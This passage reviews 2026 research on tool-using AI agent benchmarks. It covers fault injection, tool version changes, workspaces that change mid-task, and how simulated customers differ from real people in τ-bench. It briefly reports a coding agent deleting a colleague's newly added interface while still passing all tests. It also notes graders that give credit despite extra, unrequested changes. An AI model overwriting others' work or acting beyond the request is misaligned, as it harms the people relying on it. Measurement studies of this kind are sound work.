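Two other benchmarks use simpler tasks but cover more kinds of fault. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) altered 199 single-turn tasks from BFCL and four other benchmarks in 22 ways, producing 3,522 samples. It tested 21 models, nearly all open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

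| What changes | Example | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the request or descriptions | A typing error | Under 5 points |
| List of tools | A second tool with the same name | 10–20 points |
| Tools' names and advertised cost or speed | A distractor named as if it were cheap | About 40 points |
| Result of the first call | A timeout | About 30 points |

OpenAI's o4-mini, the only closed model, fell from 70.9% on the original tasks to 50.2% on the altered ones. The models' ranking stayed mostly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the two scores. Larger models didn't reliably lose fewer points. LoopTool-32B had the highest score on the original tasks, 77.9%, but lost 39.6 points when the first call failed, while its 8-billion-parameter version lost 29.6.

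The two largest drops partly reflect debatable grading. The misleading names lowered scores most when the correct tool had an abbreviated name. In a published example, the user asks for a type of gene mutation and the agent can choose between `mutation_type.find` and `mut_type.find`. Only `mut_type.find` counts as correct, though the request doesn't mention cost or speed.

After a failed first call, the agent passes only if it then makes the right call, even when the error is for invalid or expired credentials and repeating the call is unlikely to help. ToolMaze treats a similar refusal of access as permanent. Zhou and colleagues found that in 47% of one model's failures after such errors, the model replied without calling a tool, often telling the user that the tool seemed to have failed. Such a reply is sensible when credentials have expired, though it is a poor response to a timeout.

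In *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026), changes to tool outputs hurt performance the most. The benchmark uses 16 simulated tools and changes one stage of a call at a time, at three levels of severity. Seven models produced 15,456 results.

| What changes | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% |
| Tools' names and descriptions | 91.8% |
| Wording of the user's request | 77.3% |
| Errors and other feedback during execution | 68.8% |
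| Content of the tool's output | 45.5% |

The hardest changes removed evidence from the output, and the success rate on these was only 14.2%. Zheng and colleagues had a person check whether the original answer could still be recovered from each of 60 such outputs. It was at least partly recoverable from all 20 lightly damaged outputs, 14 of 20 moderately damaged ones and 7 of 20 heavily damaged ones. Grading requires the original answer in every case, so an honest agent would fail on most of the heavily damaged outputs because it would report that the data were missing.

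Zheng and colleagues also tested whether knowing the stage at which a failure occurs helps to fix it. They had traced GPT-5.4-mini's failures with altered tool names to the choice of tool. Adding familiar names beside the altered ones raised its score from 21 to 30 out of 30. On another 30 tasks, with badly worded requests, the failures also seemed to come from the choice of tool, and adding instructions on filling in arguments left the score at 21. A developer using a static test that recorded only success would not have known which remedy to try. However, this benchmark is also static, and the researchers found the cause without a responsive user.

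### How the error reaches the model

A model can respond differently to the same error depending on where it appears in the conversation. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tests this on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It distinguishes errors after which the agent should repeat the same call, correct the call or stop. Some errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response.

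The researchers delivered errors in several ways:

- They left the error in the tool's message, as most software does.
- They added a sentence of advice to that message, such as that a retry should succeed.
- They removed the failed call and its result and described the failure in a note, with the same advice.
- They kept the failed call in the conversation and put the note in a new message after it.

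When a temporary error was left in the tool's message, five of six mid-sized models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the failed call was removed, Llama models did badly on errors that should have made them stop. Keeping the call and adding a new message avoided this problem, and raised success on ToolMaze's announced faults by 14.2 points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32–70 billion.

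It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. That isn't surprising, because most of the faults hardly changed the final state, so there was little to regain.

Part of the benefit comes from the content of the advice. But when the researchers delivered identical advice in different forms, the form still affected the results. A model's benchmark score under faults therefore depends partly on the software around it.

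Silent faults need a different remedy, because there is no error message to move. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested software that checks each tool result and, if something is wrong, attaches a note naming the problem and the tools that could help. Woo and colleagues report that this raised success from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models on 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with silent faults. Even with these notes, the agents failed most of the tasks, so failing to notice the fault was probably only part of their difficulty.

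### Whether injected faults match real ones

All these faults are artificial, and their designers decided when they would occur. Real faults may be rarer, harder to detect or more likely to occur together. An agent could also learn to handle a benchmark's standard error messages without becoming more reliable in real use.

Zhou and colleagues reply to this objection by linking each of their 22 fault types to published research or to a problem that software developers reported on GitHub. They rechecked every GitHub report and replaced two that described something else. By their count, 18 of the 22 types have a direct match.

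The links show that such problems occur, but the tests don't always reproduce them. The issue behind the timeout test describes an agent that can wait forever because no time limit is set. In the test, the agent promptly receives a timeout message, which the real agent never got. The issue behind the malformed-response test describes a tool call that silently disappeared, but the test reports the fault. Five of the tests with duplicate tool names are based on a single issue, in which the duplicates made the software freeze. In those tests, the model has to choose between the duplicates instead.

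GitHub issues also don't show how often a problem occurs. In the altered AgentRobustBench tasks with a failed call, the first call fails every time, so the average score doesn't estimate success in everyday use. Faults can be common. Guo and colleagues found that fewer than half of their calls to ToolBench's APIs succeeded, though a company that maintains its own tools would probably see far fewer faults.

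Agents also need to handle real errors more cautiously than some tests reward. Woo and colleagues note that a timeout doesn't prove that an action failed. If the lamp agent files the exchange, gets a timeout and files it again, the shop may send two lamps. The agent should check whether the exchange exists before retrying, but AgentRobustBench gives credit only for the right tool call on the next turn.

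One alternative is to use live services. Woo and colleagues describe MCP-Atlas, which runs tasks on working servers. The errors are real, such as messages that the agent has made too many requests, but researchers can no longer ensure that every model gets the same ones.

### Tools that change between versions

A working tool can also cause trouble when its owner updates it. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) models this with 1,588 tasks in 42 fields and six successive versions of the tools. As in τ-bench, a simulated user talks to the agent and reveals details when asked. The user's goal and the required result stay the same in every version.

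Between versions, a function may get a new name or new parameters, split into several functions or merge with others. For example, a shop could replace its item-exchange function with two functions, one that reserves the new item and one that confirms the exchange. The old function may remain available or disappear. Some function descriptions are incomplete or out of date.

To keep the tasks solvable, a program runs each replacement to check that it can do what the old function did, and rejects any update that would remove an original capability. The program also finds the shortest solution to each task in each version and runs that solution to check that it makes the required changes.

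An agent passes if its changes to the database include all the required ones. Extra changes don't count against it, so an agent could pass after doing something the user never asked for. A second score also measures efficiency. If the shortest solution takes four calls and the agent takes eight, a success counts for half.

GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored highest at 42.3%. The same model scored 31.7% without Codex, so the surrounding software again made a large difference. Codex found about 90% of the tools the reference solutions needed, but these made up only about 20% of the tools it retrieved.

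The 42.3% doesn't measure how much tool changes lower success, because each version is a new set of tools to a model with no memory of earlier ones. Agents that store learned procedures and reuse them later provide a closer test of adaptation. Qiao and colleagues found that existing methods for doing this helped at first, but the gains did not last consistently as the tools changed.

### Workspaces that change during a task

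The tools in Δτ-Bench never change partway through a conversation. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Shift*, describe another benchmark, Gaia2, in which events occur independently while the agent works and the grader checks individual actions that change data. Their own benchmark makes changes during programming tasks and uses a particularly careful comparison:

1. An agent works on a task until it reaches one of nine scheduled points.
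2. A program saves the conversation, the files and the state of the tools.
3. The program restores this saved state twice. The agent continues undisturbed in one copy, and something changes in the other.
4. The grader checks each copy against the requirements that apply to it at the end.

The two runs are identical up to the change, so they match more closely than the runs in most of the conversation tests, where the whole history differs.

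SWE-Shift has 120 scenarios in 12 groups. In seven groups, the code, its tools or their surroundings change, for example when a colleague edits a file. In three groups, the request changes through a newly disclosed constraint, corrective feedback or a revised goal. In the last two, the agent has evidence that is outdated or belongs to something else.

Huang and colleagues accept a change only if ignoring it could spoil an otherwise successful run and if the agent can still finish the task with the available tools. Besides the original software tests, the grader checks whether the agent preserved a colleague's work, avoided forbidden side effects or obtained fresh evidence before finishing, depending on the scenario.

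All 17 systems did worse after a change. The table shows five of them.

| System | Undisturbed | After a change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 16.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 10.7% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence for the level claim as applied to changing workspaces, especially because it comes from recent models. But part of the drop comes from the additional checks, so the two columns don't measure exactly the same thing. In two groups, changed tools and outdated evidence, no system successfully completed any pair of runs. The systems may share a weakness, or the agents may not have known what the grader required.

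Huang and colleagues also report that only 30.2% of GPT-6 Astra's successes in the undisturbed copy were matched by a success in the changed copy. The change shouldn't be blamed for all the other failures, because Kraishan's results show how much two runs can differ without any fault, and SWE-Shift has no second undisturbed copy to measure that variation. Such variation doesn't explain the fall of more than 40 points in the average, however.

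These results are evidence against the ranking claim. The top eight systems are in the same order before and after the change, and the rank correlation across all 17 is 0.98. A developer could have used the undisturbed scores to choose among the systems, but those scores would have greatly overestimated how often the chosen system would succeed in a changing workspace.

Individual cases support the diagnosis claim. In one, a colleague adds a programming interface while the agent is working. The agent uses it at first, then deletes it while fixing the original problem. All 39 original tests pass, so an ordinary benchmark would have recorded a success. In another, the user cancels a request after the agent's action has already taken effect outside the workspace. The agent compensates for the action but still fails the checks on the workspace.

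The timing of a change affects systems differently. GPT-6 Astra's paired success rate was 20 points lower when the change came near the end of the schedule than near the start, while Kimi-K2.6's was 2 points higher. A late change leaves an agent with more finished work to protect or revise, but systems don't all make the same progress by a given stage of the schedule.

### Tool changes and goal changes

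SWE-Shift varies both tools and goals, but its paired success scores can't show whether systems that cope better with tool changes also cope better with goal changes. Every system scored zero on paired success after tool changes, so there is no variation to correlate with results after goal changes.

The results for other groups suggest that adapting to one kind of change doesn't guarantee adapting to another. Claude Fable 5.1 had a paired success rate of 60.8% when a user edited the code but only 16.2% when a hidden constraint was revealed. Thirteen of the 17 systems scored zero on the hidden constraints, while Kimi-K3 reached 63.5% on the user edits. However, the groups may just differ in difficulty, and revealing a constraint may disclose part of the original goal rather than change it.

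ToolRobustBench tests how models handle changes to both user requests and tool behavior, though its altered requests are badly worded and don't involve changing goals. Across its seven models, success with altered requests has a rank correlation of 0.25 with success with altered tool outputs and 0.71 with success under execution faults. With so few models, both figures are weak evidence, and a generally stronger model would tend to do better on both kinds of change even if the skills were unrelated.

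The ability to cope with tool changes probably overlaps only partly with the ability to cope with changing goals. A user who changes a goal usually says so, whereas a tool can return a wrong value without warning. An agent handling an exchange should try another route if a lookup fails, but stop if the customer withdraws the request. Training an agent to persist through tool errors could even make it worse at giving up an old goal, although none of these experiments tests that.

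The two kinds of trouble can occur together, as in the lamp episode. Zheng and colleagues combined five pairs of changes, including contradictory requests with misleading tool outputs. At medium severity, average success was 44.8%, compared with 62.1% for the harder change of each pair alone. If the two changes had caused failures independently, we would expect about 55%, so they probably made each other somewhat worse. At high severity, success was 20.0%, close to the 21% we would expect if the failures were independent. A test that introduces only one kind of trouble would miss any difficulty that comes from handling both.

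## Studies that replace the simulated user with real people

Scores from τ-bench and its relatives are useful only if an agent that succeeds with a simulated customer would also succeed with a person. In 2026, two research groups tested this by having people play the customer in τ-bench tasks, with the same agent and grading rule. Neither group studied people who changed their own minds, but their results show how far simulated scores can be trusted in general.

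### τ-bench with 451 people

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 US adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three people attempted each of the 165 airline and retail tasks, producing 495 conversations. Each participant read the instruction that the simulated customer normally receives, played that customer in a chat with an agent running GPT-5.2, and filled in a survey. The researchers also ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 user simulators.

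The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, up to 77.8%. The human figure comes from 495 conversations and has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 14-point gap. But 77.8% is the highest of 31 results, and the typical gap is smaller. With four models trained specifically to imitate people, the agent's success rate was below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues think this was because these models followed the role poorly, not because they were especially realistic.

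The simulated customers wrote differently from the people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% contained a polite phrase, compared with 15%. In one return task, the participant gave only a name and postcode, without a full sentence, met an error, and needed eight turns to finish, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and needed three. In another task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The participant just repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and moved on to a different request.

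Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put agents in an "easy mode" by volunteering information and cooperating when things go wrong. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, and some tasks may also have failed because people played their roles incorrectly.

### The User-Sim Index

To compare simulators with people, Zhou and colleagues combine six scores into a User-Sim Index that runs from 0 to 100. Four of the scores describe how the customer talks:

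- communication style, such as message length and politeness
- how much information the customer gives, and how early
- clarification, including questions and expressions of doubt
- reactions to trouble, such as frustration, accusations and changes of approach

Each of these is an average over several measures. If a measure has the value *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, its score is

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

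For politeness, GPT-4o's 49.0% and people's 15.3% give 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48 out of 100.

The fifth score measures how closely the simulator's survey ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The sixth measures how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, find the gap between the two rates at each level, and average the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. An average gap of 0.119, or about 12 percentage points, gives a score of 88.1. The index is the plain average of all six scores.

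| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Ratings | Outcomes | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 88.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 82.8 | 73.5 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 86.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 91.9 | 60.3 |

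DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator, 76.0, well below the 92.7 that separate groups of people scored against each other. But the index is a poor guide to whether a benchmark's success rates are accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the least realistic simulated customers, yet it reproduced the agent's success rates with real people as closely as another group of people did. GPT-5.1 talked much more like a person but reproduced those rates less closely. The outcome score is therefore more useful for estimating how often an agent will succeed, while the other parts of the index are more useful for choosing a simulator to train an agent on realistic conversations.

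The study's measure of reactions is also rough because it counts certain words anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. It includes phrases such as "instead" and "on second thought", which appeared in 19.1% of GPT-4o's messages and 8.4% of people's. This is the closest the study comes to counting changes of mind, but the phrases could also come from τ-bench's instructions, some of which tell the customer what to ask for if the first request fails.

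Telling a simulator to act more like a person did not work well. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt, push back and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for real people. But expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from the real rate of 6%. The average gap in outcomes grew from 18 to 29 points, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

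### When people disagree with the grading rule

Zhou and colleagues compared the results of τ-bench's grading rule with participants' answers about whether the agent had completed the task. Of the conversations that failed the rule, participants judged 70.6% successful. Of those that passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful.

These percentages imply that people approved of about 67% of the passed conversations, a slightly lower share than of the failed ones. They also imply that people's verdicts differed from the rule's on about 231 of the 495 conversations, or 47%. We would expect about 45% if the verdicts were unrelated. The overall success rates were still similar, at roughly 68% by people's judgement and 63.6% by the rule, so two sets of verdicts can have similar averages even when they are close to unrelated on individual conversations.

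The 33% may include some conversations in which the agent behaved correctly. One survey answer was "No, because of a policy that the agent clearly explained", and 81% of the conversations with that answer had passed the rule. In such a conversation, the customer didn't get what they wanted, but the agent was right to refuse. If the 33% includes these conversations, part of the disagreement is about what "success" means.

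The 70.6% has at least two possible explanations. The rule could be wrong, since the study used the original τ-bench tasks, including those with faulty answers. The participants could also be wrong. If an agent exchanges the desk lamp for the wrong model and says everything is done, a customer may well leave satisfied and discover the mistake only when the parcel arrives. The participants never received a parcel, so they couldn't discover mistakes that way. Someone would have to check the disputed conversations by hand to find out which explanation is more common.

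A language model's ratings are not a good substitute for people's ratings either. After the same conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than the participants did, by 1.11 points on a three-point scale. It also reported greater willingness to use the agent again, but was slightly less likely to rate the task as complete.

### Eighteen tasks in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used fewer tasks and a more varied group of people. They first ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then sorted the tasks into six levels by how many runs succeeded, from none to all five, and chose three tasks from each level. One of the easiest was to swap a desk lamp in an order for the cheapest one available.

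Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each played the customer in four of the 18 tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent. Most groups had about 40 people.

To compare simulated and human results, Seshadri and colleagues use an expected calibration error, the same kind of average gap that forms part of the User-Sim Index:

ECE = Σ *wᵢ* |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

Here *hᵢ* is the agent's success rate with people at level *i*, *sᵢ* is its success rate with the simulator, and *wᵢ* is the share of human conversations at that level. For example, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with US participants at the level where its success rate with the simulator was 0%, and in 39.0% at the level where its simulator rate was 60%. With equal weights, the error over these two levels is (30.8 + 21.0) / 2, or 25.9 points. The formula uses the absolute value of each gap, so an overestimate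 at one level can't cancel an underestimate at another.

Over all six levels, the error for US participants was 15.1 points, but their average success rate was 45.2%, only 4.8 points below the simulated average. The simulated average was 50% because the researchers chose equal numbers of tasks from each level. On these tasks, simulation was fairly accurate about overall success but much less accurate about which tasks the agent would struggle with.

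Among US participants, White people who said they mostly spoke Standard American English succeeded in 50.6% of conversations, compared with 39.4% for Black people who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The difference remained significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was almost 19 percentage points among those aged 55 and over, though only 22 of them were in the AAVE group.

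The simulated success rate of 50% was almost exactly right for one dialect group and more than 10 points too high for the other, so no single rate could be right for both. The agent more often took the right action with wrong details for speakers of African American Vernacular English, in 39.0% of conversations compared with 25.2% for the other group. Message length and politeness were nearly the same in both groups, so they don't explain the difference in success rates. The study can't show that dialect itself caused it, because the groups also differed in race and perhaps in other ways. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

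An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded in 67.0% of runs when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. On a leaderboard, a gap that size between two agents would look like a real difference in ability. Seshadri and colleagues note that the newer model may have been trained on τ-bench's tasks, so the gap may not come entirely from its skill at simulating a customer.

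They also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers to see who was at fault. The customer alone was responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. This suggests that some of the agents' lower success with people comes from participants who misread or only partly followed their instructions. Real customers can be confused too, but they don't have to learn their goals from written instructions. If Zhou and colleagues' participants made similar mistakes, simulators may overstate agents' success in everyday use by less than that study suggests.

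### Whether simulation underrates agents on hard tasks

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderately difficult ones. Part of this pattern may be regression to the mean, because they used the same simulated results to choose the hardest tasks and to compare simulated users with real people.

Suppose the agent can complete a task 20% of the time with a simulated customer. It has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five runs, and the task would then be recorded as having 0% success. The agent would probably do better in a new set of runs, whoever played the customer. For the same reason, it would tend to do worse on tasks it had completed five times out of five.

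We can get a rough idea of the size of this effect by assuming that tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The expected rate after *c* successes in five runs is then (*c* + 1) / 7:

| Successes in five runs | Recorded rate | Expected rate in new runs | Rate with US participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% | 30.8% |
| 3 | 60% | 57% | 39.0% |

On this assumption, regression accounts for nearly half of the underestimate on the hardest tasks but only about 3 of the 21 points on the moderate ones. Regression would also produce an average calibration error of 8.6 points even if people and simulators were equally likely to succeed at every task, so the published 15.1 points is probably too high. The effect would be smaller if most tasks were very easy or nearly impossible for the agent, as GPT-4o's results on τ-bench suggest. Each level has three tasks, so one unusual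 task can change a level's result considerably.

Another experiment by Seshadri and colleagues shows how unstable the levels are. When they asked the simulated customer to be less polite and reran the 18 tasks, 11 moved to a different level. The new prompt may have caused some of these moves, but five runs are too few to place a task precisely. Repeating the simulated runs with the original prompt and levels would have shown how much of the gap was due to chance.

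Zhou and colleagues largely avoid this problem by setting each task's difficulty from its average result over all their simulators. They also found an error of about 8 points between separate groups of people. Many of their simulators had errors of 10 to 13 points, so these simulators predicted the agent's success rates only slightly less accurately than another group of people did.

### Simulators that break their instructions

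In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) test whether the simulated user follows its instructions, not whether it resembles a person. They ran a GPT-5.5 agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, with seven models playing the customer. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the customer's private instructions into a list of about six criteria, such as waiting for the agent to ask before giving a phone number. It then checked each conversation against the list.

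A simulator's User Fidelity Score is the share of conversations in which it meets every criterion. This standard is strict, since a simulator that met each of six criteria 95% of the time, independently, would score about 74% (0.95⁶). Scores ranged from 59.9% for GPT-5.4-mini to 86.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

When only the simulator changed, the agent's average success ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, and its success on retail tasks ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%. In 24.4% of the agent's successful conversations, the simulated customer had broken at least one of its instructions. In one telecom conversation, for example, the customer claimed to be turning off airplane mode but never did, and the agent still passed.

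The most common fault was giving information before the agent had asked for it. Zhou and colleagues partly blame this behaviour for inflated scores, but it hardly affected the agent's success, which was 4.3 points lower on average when it occurred. Among successful conversations, however, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the customer volunteered information. A benchmark meant to test whether an agent gathers the right details can therefore give the same score when the customer has done part of that job.

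By contrast, success fell by 51.5 points on average when the simulated customer departed from its goal, for instance by stopping early or accepting something its instructions ruled out. Jain and Sandhu reasonably count these departures as errors, because the grader still checks for the original result. But a real customer who lost interest halfway through would fail by the same standard, and a simulator with a perfect score would change its goal only when the script called for it.

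The criteria are not fully reliable either. The same model wrote and applied them, and one of the two researchers checked only a small sample. In 54 telecom conversations, the customer failed to make a required change to the phone, but 23 of these met every criterion.

### Results from medicine and ordinary chat

The gap between people and simulators also appears outside τ-bench. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing and finds large differences in behaviour.

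*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated patients using language models named relevant medical conditions more often than real people using the same models. The study gave 1,298 people in the UK invented medical scenarios and asked them to name relevant conditions and choose what kind of care to seek. Some participants could consult one of three language models. When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Simulated patients who consulted the models named one in 60.7% of cases, and real people who consulted them did so in fewer than 34.5%.

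The complete scenario resembles a static benchmark, so the order of these results fits the level claim. But the participants, not the models, gave the final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, and participants often left it out. An agent that files an exchange itself doesn't depend on the customer to report its answer.

The simulated patients' scores also failed to predict where people would struggle. Bean and colleagues found no relationship between simulated patients' and real people's scores for naming conditions across the ten scenarios. A fixed correction to the simulated scores would therefore not have been enough, because the size of the error varied by scenario.

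Simulators can also mislead developers who use them for training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small chat assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a model told to play a user won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator built from real users' messages won 58.1% (±3.8 points).

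Simulators trained on real messages would not necessarily improve on the ones in τ-bench. UserLM-8B, which was trained with a similar method, scored below most general-purpose models on the User-Sim Index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Besides writing naturally, as in an open-ended chat, the simulated user in a τ-bench task must remember an order, a budget and a list of conditions.

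### People with goals of their own

The participants in both τ-bench studies played assigned customers. Seshadri and colleagues told theirs to complete every request in their instructions and not to invent information. One instruction described a customer whose card had too little credit for an order. The customer would ask to split the payment, then to cancel the most expensive item, then to switch every item to its cheapest version, and then to cancel the whole order. The requests depended on the agent's answers, but the participant didn't choose any of them.

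Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5 check each conversation and kept only those in which the participant had played the role well enough, including the character's goals and constraints. If a participant had decided that the old lamp was fine after all, the conversation might have been dropped. The check makes sense when the grader expects one fixed result, but it filters out the changes of goal that critics of static benchmarks want to study.

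Some studies come closer. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) asked 897 paid participants to shop for broad types of clothing as if for themselves. In one of the 4,146 conversations, a shopper asks for comfortable sneakers, becomes interested in a burgundy pair after seeing the results, and then asks for men's sizes. The shopper may have needed men's sizes all along, but the results seem to have prompted the interest in burgundy, much as the menu prompted the Magentic-UI users' changes. However, the assistant only recommended products, so it never had to reverse an earlier purchase.

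For *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) recruited people who needed a travel plan, a data analysis or part of a research paper for their own use. Users preferred the best agents that could talk with them during the task over agents that worked alone in 86% of comparisons for travel and 74% for data analysis. This is good evidence that a single opening request leaves out things that people care about. But users may have had those things in mind from the start and revealed them gradually, or they may have changed their goals, and the study doesn't separate the two.

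*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how agents rank when people use them for their own work. It covers more than 36,000 sessions in which some 15,000 people used a coding agent and could rate it from one to five stars whenever it stopped. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of seven groups of tasks.

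This broadly supports the ranking claim, since a developer who followed the benchmarks might have chosen the model that users liked less. But four groups out of seven is a narrow majority, and users rated only about 5% of interactions. The ratings also measured satisfaction rather than correct code. Users may have preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for its speed or its explanations, so the result doesn't show that it coped better with changing goals.

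### Customers who walk away

The best record of people giving up a goal comes from sales, not tool use. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for an adult child. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. At several points in a sample of them, Chen gave a simulator everything said so far and asked it for the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages.

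Customers who never paid showed resistance in 25.1% of their real messages, but in only 13.5% of the simulated ones. In one case, a real parent wrote that they were busy, while the simulated parent asked about the price. The simulated versions of these customers were also much more likely to be considering a purchase (40.1%, against 21.9% for the real customers). The simulator was about right on average for customers who did pay.

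Chen also tried telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. This removed nearly all of the average error, but the simulator now made eventual buyers too resistant. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested but not to match that behavior to the right customers.

That is a demanding test, because the simulator isn't told who will eventually pay. The real customer's next message reflects thoughts that the earlier conversation may not reveal. Even if a simulator perfectly reproduced the range of likely replies, its replies would seem too interested for people who later left and not interested enough for people who later paid. The instructed simulator showed this pattern, so its remaining error may be mostly unavoidable. The original simulator's replies showed too much interest, which is better evidence of a real fault.

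If simulated customers seldom lose interest by themselves, tests of withdrawn goals that rely on them will rarely require an agent to recognise that someone is leaving. But the study compares single replies and doesn't measure whether an agent with tools succeeds, and many of the people who didn't pay may never have intended to.

No published study seems to measure how well a tool-calling agent serves people who change their own goals and compare this with its success on a complete request. In IntentFlux, Zhang and colleagues change the goals but write the changes themselves. *Beyond Oracle Communication* goes further by letting the agent's questions prompt a simulated user to reconsider, and the user doesn't announce the new goal in full. However, a program still chooses the change from a list of valid alternatives. The τ-bench studies use real people but give them fixed goals.

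Researchers could combine the two by letting people use an agent for something they really want, such as an order with their own money. At the end, each person would write their final wish as one complete request, and a fresh copy of the agent would carry it out in a separate copy of the shop. The person could then judge both results without knowing which was which. If the fresh copy did clearly better, the level claim would hold for real goal changes. The test would still miss people who gave up before the end, and researchers would need to measure the effort of undoing earlier actions separately.

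### Keeping simulation alongside a smaller human check

None of these researchers proposes abandoning simulated users. Zhou and colleagues argue that simulation remains valuable because it is fast and repeatable. They recommend first using simulators to compare many agents, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. Benchmark reports should state whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions stayed the same with human users. If developers use human conversations to improve a simulator, they should test it on other human conversations.

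Seshadri and colleagues similarly recommend using several simulators and checking the results with a varied group of people. Agreement between simulators shows that a result doesn't depend on one model's habits, but it can't reveal a habit that all of them share, such as excessive patience.

The low cost of simulation is a strong argument for this division of labour. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, the simulated customer cost between 0.6 and 18 cents per conversation. Human participants in *Lost in Simulation* needed about nine minutes per task, and a company that tested with people would have to recruit and pay new ones whenever it changed its agent.

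A study with real people can easily be too small to distinguish two agents, however. Suppose two agents each succeed about 65% of the time. With 50 human conversations per agent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of almost 10 points, so only a gap of around 20 points would stand out clearly from chance. With 200 conversations per agent, a gap of about 10 points would stand out. Giving both agents the same tasks would reduce the standard error somewhat.

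Neither τ-bench study has checked rankings this way, because each tested only one agent with people. Zhou and colleagues also ran five of their simulators with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the order of the simulators stayed largely the same. This shows that some models imitate customers better than others whichever agent they talk to, but not whether people and simulators would agree on which agent is better.
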